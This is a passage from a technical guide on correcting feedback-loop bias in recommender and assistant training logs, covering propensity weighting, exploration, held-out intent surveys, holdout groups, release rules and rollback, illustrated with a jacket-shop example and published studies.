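With complete records, a team can tell which entries the model influenced, but it still has to decide what to do with them. It can leave them out, change how much each one counts in training, or change what the service shows so that the next log contains better evidence.

### Leaving out influenced records

The simplest correction is to drop the records the model influenced or give them less weight. This requires only a provenance field. It works best when the model produced nearly all of a record, as with a label it wrote itself.

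Dropping or down-weighting influenced records does little for the jacket shop. Every "light jacket" sale in the log came after the assistant had interpreted the phrase, so dropping the influenced records would leave no sales to train on. Counting them at half weight would reduce the 290 pale purchases of case 1 to 145, but there would still be no lightweight purchases. The shop could keep only the requests where the assistant had asked customers what they meant, but these would overrepresent customers patient enough to answer.

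If the log has no provenance field, a team can try to infer the influence. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start from nothing but a table of users' ratings, which they treat as a sum:

observed ratings = true ratings + ratings induced by the recommender

Separating logged ratings into users' own preferences and the recommender's effect requires assumptions, and this method's are strong. It assumes that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated, and that users accept suggestions with a constant probability α. It also assumes that each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings stay about the same, and that the recommender's effect is too small to dominate the data.

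A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then breaks the table into patterns, such as "people who like one crime film like the others", and gives each a strength. If a pattern has strength σ in the observed ratings, its strength in the true ratings is

(√(1 + 4ασ²) − 1) / (2ασ)

With α = 1, the method shrinks a strong pattern from 2 to 0.78 but a weak one only from 0.2 to 0.19. In effect, it attributes much of any strong shared pattern to the recommender.

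Sinha and colleagues compared the corrected ratings with the observed ones and calculated the share of ratings that looked influenced.

| Dataset | Source of feedback | Share that looked influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two collections | None | 4–5% |
| MusicLab (songs), download counts hidden | None | 11% |
| MusicLab, download counts visible | Other listeners' choices | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
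| MovieLens, three collections | Recommender | 28–38% |

The order is encouraging, but the method still flagged 11% of ratings from listeners who saw neither recommendations nor download counts. The researchers were also surprised that ratings of beer and wine scored higher than ratings of fine foods. They suggest that features such as a wine's age affect everyone's ratings, which would reflect shared taste rather than influence. A team could use the scores to decide which records to inspect first, but dropping every high-scoring record would probably remove real preferences too. Sinha and colleagues left retraining on the corrected ratings to future work.

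### Weighting records by propensity

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) keeps all the records but gives more weight to those that the system was unlikely to produce. It requires the logged propensity of each display. If the system shows an item with probability p, then

estimated result of always showing it = (1/N) × sum of (result / p)

where N is the number of requests and the sum covers only those for which the system showed the item. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Each request enters the sum with probability p and then counts 1/p times, so its expected contribution is p × (result / p), which is simply the result. To train a model this way, engineers multiply its error on each example by 1/p.

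With 10% random exploration, the log in case 1 holds 36 lightweight purchases and 261 pale ones per 1,000 requests. Weighting turns these into 36/0.1 = 360 and 261/0.9 = 290, so the engineers' rule now picks "low weight". The weighted counts correspond to the purchase rates of 0.36 and 0.29 that the shop would find by showing both kinds equally often. In case 2, the corrected share of "low weight" no longer climbs to 99%. It is 360/650, or 55%, after every round, whatever the previous shares were.

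The estimate becomes less reliable as p shrinks, because it depends on fewer purchases, each with a larger weight. For 1,000 requests, the figures for lightweight jackets are as follows.

| Chance of display | Weight of each purchase | Expected purchases | Estimated rate and its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 180 | 0.36 ± 0.02 |
| 10% | 10 | 36 | 0.36 ± 0.06 |
| 1% | 100 | 3.6 | 0.36 ± 0.19 |
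| 0% | – | 0 | None |

The two kinds of jacket differ by only 0.07, so the shop could easily pick the wrong one when the chance of display is 1%. When the chance is 0%, there are no records to weight.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N reduces the variability but introduces a small bias. In the jacket shop, this means dividing purchases by the actual number of displays.

They can also clip the weights, or cap them at some maximum. If the chance of display is 1% and the cap is 20, the 3.6 lightweight purchases count as 72 instead of 360, and "pale" again scores higher, with 290. Clipping undervalues whatever the model rarely showed, so a cap that is too low brings back the old misreading. A team that clips should check which readings reach the cap.

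Wrong propensities also distort the result. In the earlier jacket sale record, an engineer who used 0.8 instead of the overall propensity of 0.72 would underestimate the white jacket's sales by 10%, because 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. The problem is greater when nobody logged the propensities. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey from 2020, described obtaining proper propensities as an open question.

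*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) tests the method on recommendations and compares them to medical treatments. A doctor sees how a patient responds to one drug, but not how the patient would have responded to another. Similarly, a film service usually has ratings only for the films people chose to watch.

In their first test, the researchers filled in a table of film ratings so that they knew every "true" rating, then revealed 5% of the table, mostly high ratings. They compared two sets of predictions. One wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other to the same number of four-star films.

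| | One-star films predicted as five | Four-star films predicted as five |
|---|---|---|
| True average error | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Unweighted estimate | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| IPS estimate | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimate made the much worse predictions look better, because one-star ratings hardly ever appeared in the data.

The second test used real ratings. Yahoo's listeners had chosen which songs to rate, but for the test data 5,400 of them each rated ten random songs. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a mock shop, 290 paid participants looked for the coat they most wanted, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error less in this case, from 1.20 to 1.09.

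Schnabel and colleagues used some of Yahoo's random ratings to estimate the propensities, and the unweighted model did not have this information, so the coat result is probably a better guide for a shop without random data. Neither experiment tested whether a model understood a request.

*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes methods based on weighting as widely used. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) lists high variance and the need for accurate propensities as drawbacks of weighting.

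*Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) uses a related calculation to estimate how many people would have bought an item anyway. It weights purchases made without a recommendation by 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the item was recommended, and subtracts the result. If 12% of customers buy a printer when the shop recommends it and 9% when it doesn't, the recommendation adds three percentage points. Purchases made without the recommendation are better evidence of what customers came to buy, although an earlier recommendation may have influenced those too.

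### Users who choose for themselves

A logged propensity describes only the system's choice of what to show, but users also choose among the items they see. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2017) shows how users' choices can distort rankings based on average ratings.

Suppose a shop sells two printers. Before personal taste, printer A is worth 0.8 to the average buyer and printer B is worth 0.4. Each printer has a 30% chance of suiting a particular shopper in a way she can see for herself, which makes it worth 1 more to her. She adds any such extra value to the printer's score on the page and buys the one with the higher total.

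While A ranks first, it sells to the 30% of shoppers it suits and to the 49% whom neither printer suits. Its average rating is 0.8 + 0.30/0.79 = 1.18. B sells only to people it suits, so its average rating is 1.4, higher than A's even though B is the worse printer. If the shop then ranks B first, B also starts selling to people it doesn't suit, and its rating falls.

Schmit and Riquelme prove that, in a model of this kind, ratings can keep misleading a fixed share of users however much data the service collects. Even algorithms designed to explore have this problem, because they still average the ratings of people who chose the item. One example is Thompson sampling, which tries each option in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best.

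Assigning items at random would remove this bias, but the researchers note that this is often infeasible or too expensive. A website can't make someone stay in a particular hotel, for example. They suggest asking users how an item compared with their expectations, because those already include personal taste. They did not test this question on people, and it doesn't help with clicks or purchases.

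A log from a service that works well can still be poor training data. In one simulation with 100 items and 20,000 ratings, a model trained on ratings of random items came close to perfect recommendations. Another model, trained on ratings collected while users were receiving perfect recommendations, did little better than no recommendations at all.

Differences between users also help. Once the ratings are unbiased, people with unusual tastes try the less popular items without prompting, so the service needs little deliberate exploration. Schmit and Riquelme recommend making new items easy to find, as Netflix does with its "Recently Added" row. But their users can choose from the whole catalogue. The jacket shop's customers see only one kind of jacket, so the shop cannot learn from their choices that the assistant misread what they wanted.

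### What exploration adds and what it costs

If the system never acts on a reading, only exploration can show how customers would respond to it. (Alexa's repaired rewriter likewise needed recent sessions in which it had left the request unchanged.) The shop has to choose the exploratory requests at random and log the probability of choosing each one. If it shows lightweight jackets only in summer, for example, it can't tell whether customers are responding to the display or the weather.

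Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, studied exploration with data from Yahoo's front page, where the company had shown news articles at random. To produce the log that a chosen recommender would have collected itself, they kept only the records where it would have shown the same article. For exploration, they let the recommender pick articles at random, with higher-scoring articles more likely to be picked. They then trained and tested new models on each log, scoring each model from 0 to 1 on how high it ranked the relevant articles.

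| How the log arose | Score of a new BPR model | Score of a new WARP model |
|---|---|---|
| Random articles | 0.222 | 0.240 |
| BPR chose, without exploration | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| BPR chose, with exploration | 0.796 | 0.797 |

WARP, another ranking method, did better than BPR on random data but worse on the log that BPR had collected. With exploration, the two were level. This fits the idea that a log favours the kind of model that produced it, but the differences are too small to establish it. The margins of error were between 0.03 and 0.10, and when the researchers repeated the test on random articles, both scores changed by about 0.01, roughly as much as the differences between the methods.

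All the models trained on logs from real recommenders scored about the same or lower with exploration, which Jadidinejad and colleagues describe as a loss of performance. But exploration also spread the log over more articles, which makes the test harder, so the lower scores don't show how much readers would lose.

The jacket example shows the cost more directly. Suppose the assistant reads every request as "low weight", which sells better, and the shop shows pale jackets for 100 of every 1,000 requests, chosen at random. Sales fall 2%, from 360 to 353, which costs $140 at a profit of $20 per jacket. If the assistant had read every request as "pale" instead, showing lightweight jackets for 100 random requests would have raised sales from 290 to 297. The shop doesn't know beforehand whether sales will rise or fall.

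Some customers are worse off too. Of the 100 who see pale jackets, 60 meant "low weight", and their chance of buying falls from 50% to 15%. The other 40 now see the kind they wanted. The sales figures also leave out customers annoyed enough not to come back.

A shop can limit these costs by exploring only on ambiguous requests and only among plausible readings, since showing toner to someone who asked for "black ink cartridge" would teach it little. It can also explore less once it has an answer. With 10% exploration, the gap of 0.07 would be twice the estimate's standard deviation after about 3,200 requests. Some exploration has to continue because the meaning of a phrase can change.

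Exploration is unacceptable when a wrong guess could do harm that the user has not agreed to. If a shopping agent can spend up to $100 without asking, and it acts on its second-best reading of a request, it spends the customer's money on something she probably didn't mean. She can return a jacket, but perhaps not a train ticket. The agent could instead explore by showing her two possible baskets in random order and paying only for the one she approves.

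### Adjusting for the whole feedback loop

Ordinary weighting has difficulty with services that never recommend the same item to a user twice. After the first recommendation, the propensity is zero. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, address this with an algorithm called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). It repeats four steps:

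1. Save the probability with which the current model recommends each item to each user.
2. Make the recommendations and collect the ratings.
3. Weight each rating by the inverse of its saved probability, with an adjustment for items that the system could not recommend at the time.
4. Retrain the model on the weighted ratings from all rounds.

The method works because past ratings influence the next recommendation only through the model's current estimate of what users like. Given this estimate, the recommendation is a random draw with a known probability. Engineers can therefore correct for the feedback loop without knowing users' true tastes, by changing only how the ratings are weighted in training.

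The weights are easiest to see when the system makes one recommendation per round and never repeats a pairing of user and item. Let N be the number of possible pairings, s the round in which a pairing came up, t the current round and P the saved probability. Scaled so that a purely random recommendation has a weight of 1, the weight is

[(t − s) + (N − t) / ((N − s + 1) × P)] / (N − s)

With 1,000 pairings, a recommendation from round 50 has a weight of 0.15 by round 100 if the system was ten times as likely as a random system to make it, and a weight of 9.5 if it was one-tenth as likely.

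CAFL needs three assumptions:

- Recommending one item does not affect ratings of other items or by other users in the same round. This fails if two printers on a page compete for the same buyer.
- A recommendation has the same effect on a user's rating in every round. The bored viewer from the first section breaks this assumption, though Krauth and colleagues suggest that a model of how tastes change could be added.
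- The system had some chance of recommending each item to each user in at least one round. This fails in case 1 of the jacket example, where the assistant never shows a lightweight jacket.

In simulations, CAFL predicted ratings more accurately than the same model without correction. A model trained on random items was usually more accurate still. Krauth and colleagues repeated an earlier team's test with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items. The mean squared error was 2.00 without correction, 1.90 with the earlier team's method and 1.82 with CAFL, which is 9% lower than without correction. Nearly half of the simulated recommender's recommendations came from outside each user's top 100 items, so it explored far more than most shops would. A system that explored less would have larger weights and less reliable estimates.

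CAFL made recommendations less alike across users in a simulation built from film ratings, but more alike in one based on Chaney and colleagues' invented population. Learning from random items also made recommendations more alike in the second simulation, so Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback was not the cause there. Breaking the feedback loop therefore may not restore variety by itself.

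### Customers who accept substitutes

For the jacket shop, CAFL would weight each sale by the propensities from that sale's round and get the same rates as before, 0.36 and 0.29. Both methods therefore give a split of 55 to 45, although 60% of customers mean "low weight" and 40% mean "pale".

The remaining error comes from customers who buy the kind of jacket they didn't mean. They account for 60 of every 360 lightweight purchases and 90 of every 290 pale ones. These are real sales and the weights count them correctly, so more data would only make the shop more certain of the 55% estimate. The error can even put "pale" first, as in the earlier variant where customers who meant "pale" were keener to buy.

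The shop can remove the error if it knows how often people buy each kind. If w is the share who mean "low weight", then the purchase rate for lightweight jackets is

0.5w + 0.15(1 − w) = 0.36

which gives w = 0.6. But the log doesn't contain the figures 0.5 and 0.15, because it doesn't show what each buyer meant.

Showing both kinds on the same page would help, because nobody would have to settle for the kind they didn't mean. If customers still bought the kind they meant with probability 0.5, the shop would sell 300 lightweight and 200 pale jackets per 1,000 requests, matching the true 3:2 split. The shop would need to randomize which kind came first. This method doesn't work for a voice assistant that can play only one song at a time. Also, if one group buys more readily than the other, purchases would still overstate how common that group's reading is.

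Exposure correction also makes confirmed labels more effective. If confirmed requests make up 20% of the training data and the engineers also weight the purchases by propensity, the share of "low weight" settles at 56% instead of the earlier 75%. To get closer to 60%, the shop could ask a random sample of customers what they meant. With 500 honest answers, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about two percentage points and would not depend on what anyone bought.

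## Testing a retrained model against held-out intent

After a team corrects its log and trains a new model on it, it still has to check whether the model understands users any better. The usual test in machine learning is a random split, where engineers train the model on, say, 80% of the log and measure how well it predicts the other 20%. This shows whether the model has just memorised its examples, but it can't detect a misreading that affects the whole log, because both parts contain it.

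### Why a random split of the log fails

In case 1 of the jacket example, the assistant reads every request for a "light jacket" as "pale", so every purchase in the log is of a pale jacket. No matter how the engineers split the log, the retrained model agrees with 100% of the purchases in the test set but only 40% of the users. Here is how it compares with two other models.

| Model | Agrees with logged purchases | Agrees with all users | Agrees with users who meant low weight | Agrees with users who meant pale |
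|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks "pale" | 100% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks "low weight" | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Picks "low weight" 60% of the time | 40% | 52% | 60% | 40% |

The model that always picks "low weight" would match the intent of more users than the current model does, but it would fail every test case. Testing on the latest month instead of a random part of the log would not help, because the same assistant chose what users saw that month.

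Average agreement with users ranks "always low weight" above the model that varies its reading, even though "always low weight" never shows a pale jacket to anyone who wants one, so the team also needs the last two columns. If the assistant can show both kinds of jacket on one page, the team can count a page as correct when it includes the kind the user meant. The team should then track how often the assistant hedges on clear requests, because a model can learn to avoid committing itself, as Cursor's did with its clarifying questions.

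*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) found a similar problem in real ratings from Yahoo's internet radio service. About 65% of surveyed listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. For a song they loved, 94% of listeners said they would rate it "very often", compared with 37% for a song they felt neutral about. A test on such ratings mostly measures how well a model predicts opinions about songs that people cared enough to rate.

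Marlin and colleagues trained their models on these ratings but tested them on ratings of randomly chosen songs. Making the standard model more complex improved its fit to the training ratings but slightly increased its error on random songs. A model that also accounted for which songs people choose to rate cut the average error from 1.21 to 0.71 on a five-point scale. To get that result, the researchers had to set part of the model using 400 other listeners' ratings of random songs. When the model learned that part during training, it still beat the standard model, but by less.

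### Building a held-out intent set

A team can build a held-out intent set in five steps.

1. Pick requests at random as they arrive, before the assistant interprets them. A sample of completed sales would be skewed. In case 1, 200 of every 290 buyers meant "pale", so 69% of a sample of buyers would say "pale" instead of 40%.
2. Ask some of these users what they meant before they see any results. Offer the likely meanings in random order, allow more than one answer and include "something else".
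3. Have people review requests where asking is impractical, such as a spoken request from someone who is driving. The reviewers should see the user's words and the earlier part of the session, but not the model's reading or the results. They also need to be able to answer "can't tell".
4. Keep a randomly chosen group of users on something other than the new model, so that there is a comparison after release.
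5. Bar all of this material from training, including copies in other datasets and later messages in which the user repeats the answer.

In step 2, the software should record which interpretation the assistant would have chosen, then give the customer what she asked for. The question is then less of a nuisance to her, because answering it gets her the right jackets.

Human review covers more cases than asking users does. Amazon's *Large Scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* describes annotation as unobtrusive and applicable to all situations, whereas direct feedback from users is rare. The paper's system uses direct feedback when it exists and otherwise uses predictions from models trained on users' feedback and annotators' labels. Those predictions are useful for monitoring a service, but they don't belong in a held-out intent set, because a model's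 errors could then be mistaken for users' intentions.

Reviewers can also guess wrong. The shop can measure how often by giving them some requests that users have already explained, but withholding the explanations. If the reviewers' guesses match the users' explanations for 95% of requests about ink cartridges but only 60% of those about light jackets, the shop can rely on reviewers for cartridges and keep asking users about jackets.

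### How many answers a test needs

Suppose 400 users answer and 60% say they meant "low weight". The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.048

or about 5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

If a type of request makes up 10% of traffic, the shop has to sample about 4,000 requests to get 400 answers about that type, even if everyone replies. If 3% reply, which is typical of the surveys below, it has to survey about 133,000 users. It can avoid most of this by sampling the rare type more heavily. The word "light" identifies these requests, so the shop could survey only about 13,300 users whose requests contain it. It then has to give their answers less weight in any average over all requests.

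Comparing two models takes fewer answers if both models interpret the same requests. Suppose they agree on 360 of the 400, and of the other 40, the new model interprets 26 correctly and the current model interprets 14 correctly. The new model is ahead by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the result is nearly conclusive. If each model had its own sample of 400 users, the margin of error would be about 7 points. The shop should therefore store the requests with everything the models need to interpret them, such as the earlier messages in the session.

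### Estimating what users meant from sales

The answers can also help the shop interpret its ordinary sales. To correct the 55 to 45 split that remains after adjusting for exposure, the shop needs to know how often people buy each kind of jacket, given what they meant. It can estimate this by asking a random sample of customers what they meant at the end of their sessions, including customers who bought nothing.

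If the answers show that 50% buy the kind they meant and 15% buy the other, the share who meant "low weight" is (0.36 − 0.15)/(0.5 − 0.15) = 0.6. The method works even for the log in case 1, which contains no lightweight jackets. Pale jackets sold at a rate of 0.29, and (0.5 − 0.29)/0.35 is also 0.6. Once the shop knows how often disappointed customers buy anyway, it can infer from the weak sales of pale jackets that most people wanted something else.

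The estimate is less precise than a direct count of the answers. With 400 answers, its standard deviation is about 6 points, compared with 2.4 for the count. But the shop can reuse the two probabilities in later months. If the purchase rate for lightweight jackets falls from 0.36 to 0.325, the shop can lower its estimated share from 60% to 50% without asking anyone another question. A price rise or a cold spring would change how readily people buy, though, so the shop needs to remeasure the probabilities from time to time.

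### Test data from random exposure

Several research datasets avoid the system's influence by recording how people respond to randomly chosen items. Two of them, the Yahoo ratings (known as Yahoo! R3) and the coat ratings collected by Schnabel and colleagues, appeared in the last section. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) produced a much larger one, *KuaiRand*, on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users.

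| | Yahoo! R3 | Coat | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5,400 volunteers | 290 paid workers | 27,285 users, who did not know |
| Random items per person | 10 songs out of 1,000 | 16 coats out of 300 | About 43 videos on average, out of 7,583 |
| Random records | 54,000 | 4,640 | 1,186,059 |
| What people did | Rated each song from 1 to 5 | Rated each coat from 1 to 5 | Clicked, liked, kept watching or gave other signals, 12 in all |

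From 22 April to 8 May 2022, whenever Kuaishou's recommender produced a list for one of the selected users, the software had some chance of replacing one of the videos with a random one. The random videos appeared in users' normal feeds, so users probably reacted more naturally than volunteers who have agreed to rate ten songs.

Each design still leaves some people out. Yahoo's listeners had to click on a link to take part, and the 5,400 had already rated at least ten of the songs in question. Kuaishou selected over 200,000 users, but Gao and colleagues kept only those who had seen ten or more random videos, which probably favours heavy users. For commercial reasons, they did not disclose the probability of inserting a random video. A company that builds such a set for its own use should record that probability with every display.

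A more basic limit is that responses remain ambiguous even when random exposure removes the effect of the system's selection of items, as with the jacket shop's corrected sales. These datasets can test whether a model predicts ratings or clicks on items people would not normally see. To test whether a model interpreted a request correctly, a shop has to ask customers what they wanted.

### Asking users what they came for

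*User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021) explains that a recommender, unlike a search engine, has no typed query to show what someone wants. Scrolling, for example, can be a bad sign if a listener wants music immediately but a good one if she is browsing. The researchers asked Spotify listeners directly, using interviews and an in-app survey, and automatically grouped the answers to identify eight intents, such as finding background music or getting quickly to a saved playlist.

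They then collected 200,000 judgements about intent and satisfaction from 116,000 users and tried to predict satisfaction from behaviour. A single model for all listeners did little better than chance, even with the stated intent as an input. A model that let the meaning of each action vary with the intent, while sharing information between intents, was over 20% more accurate. The time a listener took to find something helped predict her satisfaction when she wanted her saved music, but helped little when she wanted music in the background.

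*Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke, 2023) repeated the study on Videoland, a Dutch video service, and found a weaker effect. Knowing the viewer's intent improved predictions of who was very dissatisfied, but made no clear difference to predictions of who was satisfied. The Videoland results are less certain than Spotify's because they are based on only 2,632 complete responses.

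Spotify's survey let people choose one intent, whereas Videoland's let viewers choose several, and they picked 2.18 on average. A held-out test that allows only one answer may therefore count a correct reading as wrong. Videoland also showed its survey only after a viewer had spent seven seconds on the homepage. A held-out set collected this way would miss anyone who found a programme sooner, and those are presumably people who knew what they wanted.

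The question may have changed what people did. Viewers who reached the list of intents, which mentioned adding titles to a watchlist, made 0.09 bookmarks per session, compared with 0.03 across all sessions. Bénédict and colleagues suggest that some may have learned about the feature from the survey, although people who already used it may also have been more willing to answer.

Neither study tested whether the service had correctly inferred what its users wanted. Both used stated intent to interpret behaviour, whereas a held-out test compares it with the intent the model inferred. Some systems don't ask users what they want. *IntentRec* (2024), for instance, predicts Netflix users' intent from implicit signals. Labels inferred this way can't serve as an independent test, because they come from the behaviour whose meaning is in doubt.

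### Facebook's survey, as a test and as training data

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in Facebook's feed of short videos. Every day, Meta asks users in some randomly selected viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta compared the answers with the rules it had been using to infer interest. Users confirmed only 48.3% of the videos that the rules had identified as matching their interests.

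The company then trained a small model on the answers, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs.

| | Earlier rules | Model trained on the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that users confirmed (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Confirmed matches that the method found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Facebook now uses the model's score to move videos up or down in the ranking. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%.

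The 48.3% figure is strong evidence that inferred interests can be badly wrong, because the earlier rules were not fitted to the survey answers. The later improvements are harder to interpret because Meta used the same question to collect training labels and to measure the result. A model that learned to find videos people rate highly on impulse would also have done well. The rise in engagement is separate evidence, but it has the weaknesses described in earlier sections. Meta could have strengthened the case by setting aside a random group of users, never training on their answers, and asking them a different question, such as what they had opened the app to find.

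### Users who don't answer

Few people respond to these surveys. Bénédict and colleagues report response rates of 3% at Videoland and 4.5% in the original Spotify study. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports about 2% for a large recommender at Google, where satisfied users were more likely to answer.

Suppose the jacket shop shows pale jackets to 10,000 people and then asks what they meant. Only 2% of non-buyers answer, compared with 4% of buyers.

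| | Meant low weight | Meant pale |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 900, of whom 36 answer | 2,000, of whom 80 answer |
| People who bought nothing | 5,100, of whom 102 answer | 2,000, of whom 40 answer |
| All answers | 138 | 120 |

Only 53% of the answers are "low weight", although 60% of the customers meant it. The shop can correct this by weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate, as in the last section. Each buyer's answer then counts for 25 people and each non-buyer's for 50, which restores the totals of 6,000 and 4,000.

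Christakopoulou and colleagues used this method with a model that predicted each user's chance of answering, and they capped the weights. In a live test, unsatisfying experiences decreased overall, with the largest decrease among people who seldom answer surveys, but increased slightly among those who answer most often. *USM* (2024) also models who answers surveys in a feed. In its A/B tests, the rates at which users reported sexual or inappropriate content fell by 1.44% to 3.9%.

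Weighting fails if the decision to answer depends on something the shop hasn't recorded. For example, people who meant "low weight" may be more irritated by a page of pale jackets and so ignore the question more often than other non-buyers, but the shop's records wouldn't show this. Asking before the results appear avoids this particular problem, since nobody has seen the jackets yet. The shop can also offer a small payment to a random sample of those who didn't answer and compare their replies with the ones it already has.

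### Answers that change after the fact

A customer who has bought a cream jacket may come to believe, or at least say, that she wanted a pale one. If half of the 90 people per 1,000 who meant "low weight" but bought a pale jacket did this, the reported share of "low weight" would fall from 60% to 55.5%, and the model's misreading would affect the test too.

For this reason, the main test set should contain only answers given before the results appear. But the buying probabilities used earlier need answers from the end of the session, because it would be unreasonable to ask a customer what she meant and then deliberately show her the wrong jackets. The shop can check these later answers by comparing the group asked beforehand with the group asked afterwards. If 60% say "low weight" beforehand and 55.5% say so afterwards, the gap suggests rationalisation. Detecting a gap that small takes about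 1,000 answers in each group, after correcting for who replied.

### Holdout groups

A held-out intent set tests whether a model interprets requests correctly, but it doesn't measure how months of use affect people. To measure that, a company can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model. It should assign users by account rather than by device, because a customer who uses the new model on her phone and the old one on her laptop belongs to neither group.

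The most detailed analysis, *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022), comes from medicine. Its example is a score that predicts the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. If researchers then update the score using these women's records, the risk factors look less dangerous than they are, and women who need aspirin may not get it. The paper proposes calculating no score for a random group of patients, treating them according to normal practice, and training the next score on their records.

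Patients in the holdout group lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that using a holdout group can still be the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm to that group, whereas a biased update gives everyone a less accurate score. Enlarging the group exposes more patients to worse treatment but makes the next score more accurate. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-chosen group size keeps the total harm growing no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N people. At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large would bear only about 100 times the harm.

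A holdout group used to train the next model can't also provide an independent test of that model, so a shop that wants both training data and a test needs two groups. If the held-out customers stay on the previous assistant, the comparison shows what the new model changed, but it won't reveal a misreading of what customers wanted that both models share. A plain page with both kinds of jacket in random order is a better baseline.

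Held-out customers may still see advertisements based on the new model's inferences about what users want, so the advertising system has to apply the same list of held-out accounts.

### Keeping the test set current and unseen

A test set becomes outdated as products and phrases change. Gao and colleagues note that videos on Kuaishou become outdated very quickly, and the meaning of a phrase can change just as fast if a popular new product has "Light" in its name. The shop could collect 100 new answers a month and use those from the last four months for its main test. It should also keep the older answers for comparison. If an old model scores worse on the new answers than on the old ones, the requests have probably changed, since the model has not.

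The set also loses its value if the model learns from it. Engineers can easily forbid training on the answers, but they can still leak them by using them to choose between versions of the model. Suppose they train 20 versions that all understand 60% of requests, test each on the same 400 answers and keep the best. If the versions' errors were independent, the chosen version would appear to understand nearly 65%. In practice, the versions make many of the same mistakes, which would reduce this overestimate but not eliminate it.

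The shop can solve this by keeping two test sets. The engineers use one to choose between versions, and someone outside the team keeps the other and runs it only on the version proposed for release. The shop will also want some confirmed answers for training, where the jacket calculations showed they are valuable. When it first selects a user, it should randomly assign her answers to one of these three uses.

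### Deciding whether to release

The team should compare the new model with both the one now in service and an old frozen model, whose parameters have not changed since. Case 2 of the jacket example shows why it needs both. The share of requests that the assistant reads as "pale" falls with each retraining, from 50% to 10% over ten rounds, but never by more than 5.4 points in a single round. A rule that blocks any model that loses more than 6 points against its predecessor would therefore block none of them. If the rule used the frozen model for comparison instead, it would block the model from the second round.

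Each comparison should report results separately for different groups of users and types of request. Useful groups include new customers, speakers of each language, people who shop through an agent and, for an ambiguous phrase, the people who intended each meaning. Small groups give imprecise results. If 160 of the 400 people who answered meant "pale", the margin of error for results from those 160 is about 8 percentage points.

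The team should also write down its release rules before it sees any results. With GPT-4o, OpenAI let positive user data outweigh testers' doubts, which shows how hard it is to stop a release on judgement alone. The team could start with rules like these.

| Result on the held-out intent set | Decision |
|---|---|
| Clearly worse than the current or the frozen model | Block |
| Better on average, but one group or request type loses more than the agreed amount | Block, or keep the current model for those requests |
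| Worse, while agreement with logged purchases improves | Block, and look for contamination in the log |
| Too few answers to tell | Collect more before a full release |
| At least as good for every group with enough answers | Release in stages |

The acceptable loss depends on how much harm a misreading can do. A loss of a few points may be tolerable when the assistant only chooses which jackets to display, but not when it can spend the customer's money. If the team tests 20 groups at a 5% significance threshold, about one will look worse by chance even if nothing has changed. The team can check a surprising result with new answers from that group before abandoning the release.

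Once the release begins, the shop can keep asking users of both models what they meant and whether they got it. Random assignment alone does not make these answers comparable because, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out, responses are optional even in an A/B test, so non-response bias remains. If the new model drives unhappy customers away before the question appears, its ratings will rise. The shop should therefore compare how many people answered under each model before comparing what they said.

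### Why restoring the old model is not enough

If a bad model passes the test and is deployed, restoring the old one helps users at once. But the log still contains what the bad model recorded, and the next model will be trained on it.

Suppose a new assistant reads "light" as "pale" in every request for a light jacket. It handles 1,000 of these requests a week for ten weeks, and the log gains 2,900 sales of pale jackets. The shop then restores an older assistant that always reads "light" as "lightweight", which adds 360 sales of lightweight jackets a week. If the engineers train on all these sales and pick the reading with the most purchases, any retraining in the first eight weeks after the rollback will bring the misreading back.

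A full rollback therefore has several parts:

1. Pause automatic retraining, so that the faulty records don't produce another model.
2. Run the old model on the current held-out intent set before relying on it. It may have had a milder form of the same misreading, and it may not know newer products.
3. Use the model-version field to find every training example that the bad model produced. Withdraw the labels but keep the requests, the displays and the sales, which the team needs to measure the damage.
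4. Trace the readings into other systems, such as customer profiles, advertising and any model that trained on the assistant's output.
5. Retrain from parameters that predate the bad data. Continuing from the faulty model could preserve part of what it learned.
6. Test the result as a new release, with answers from users who were not in the training data.

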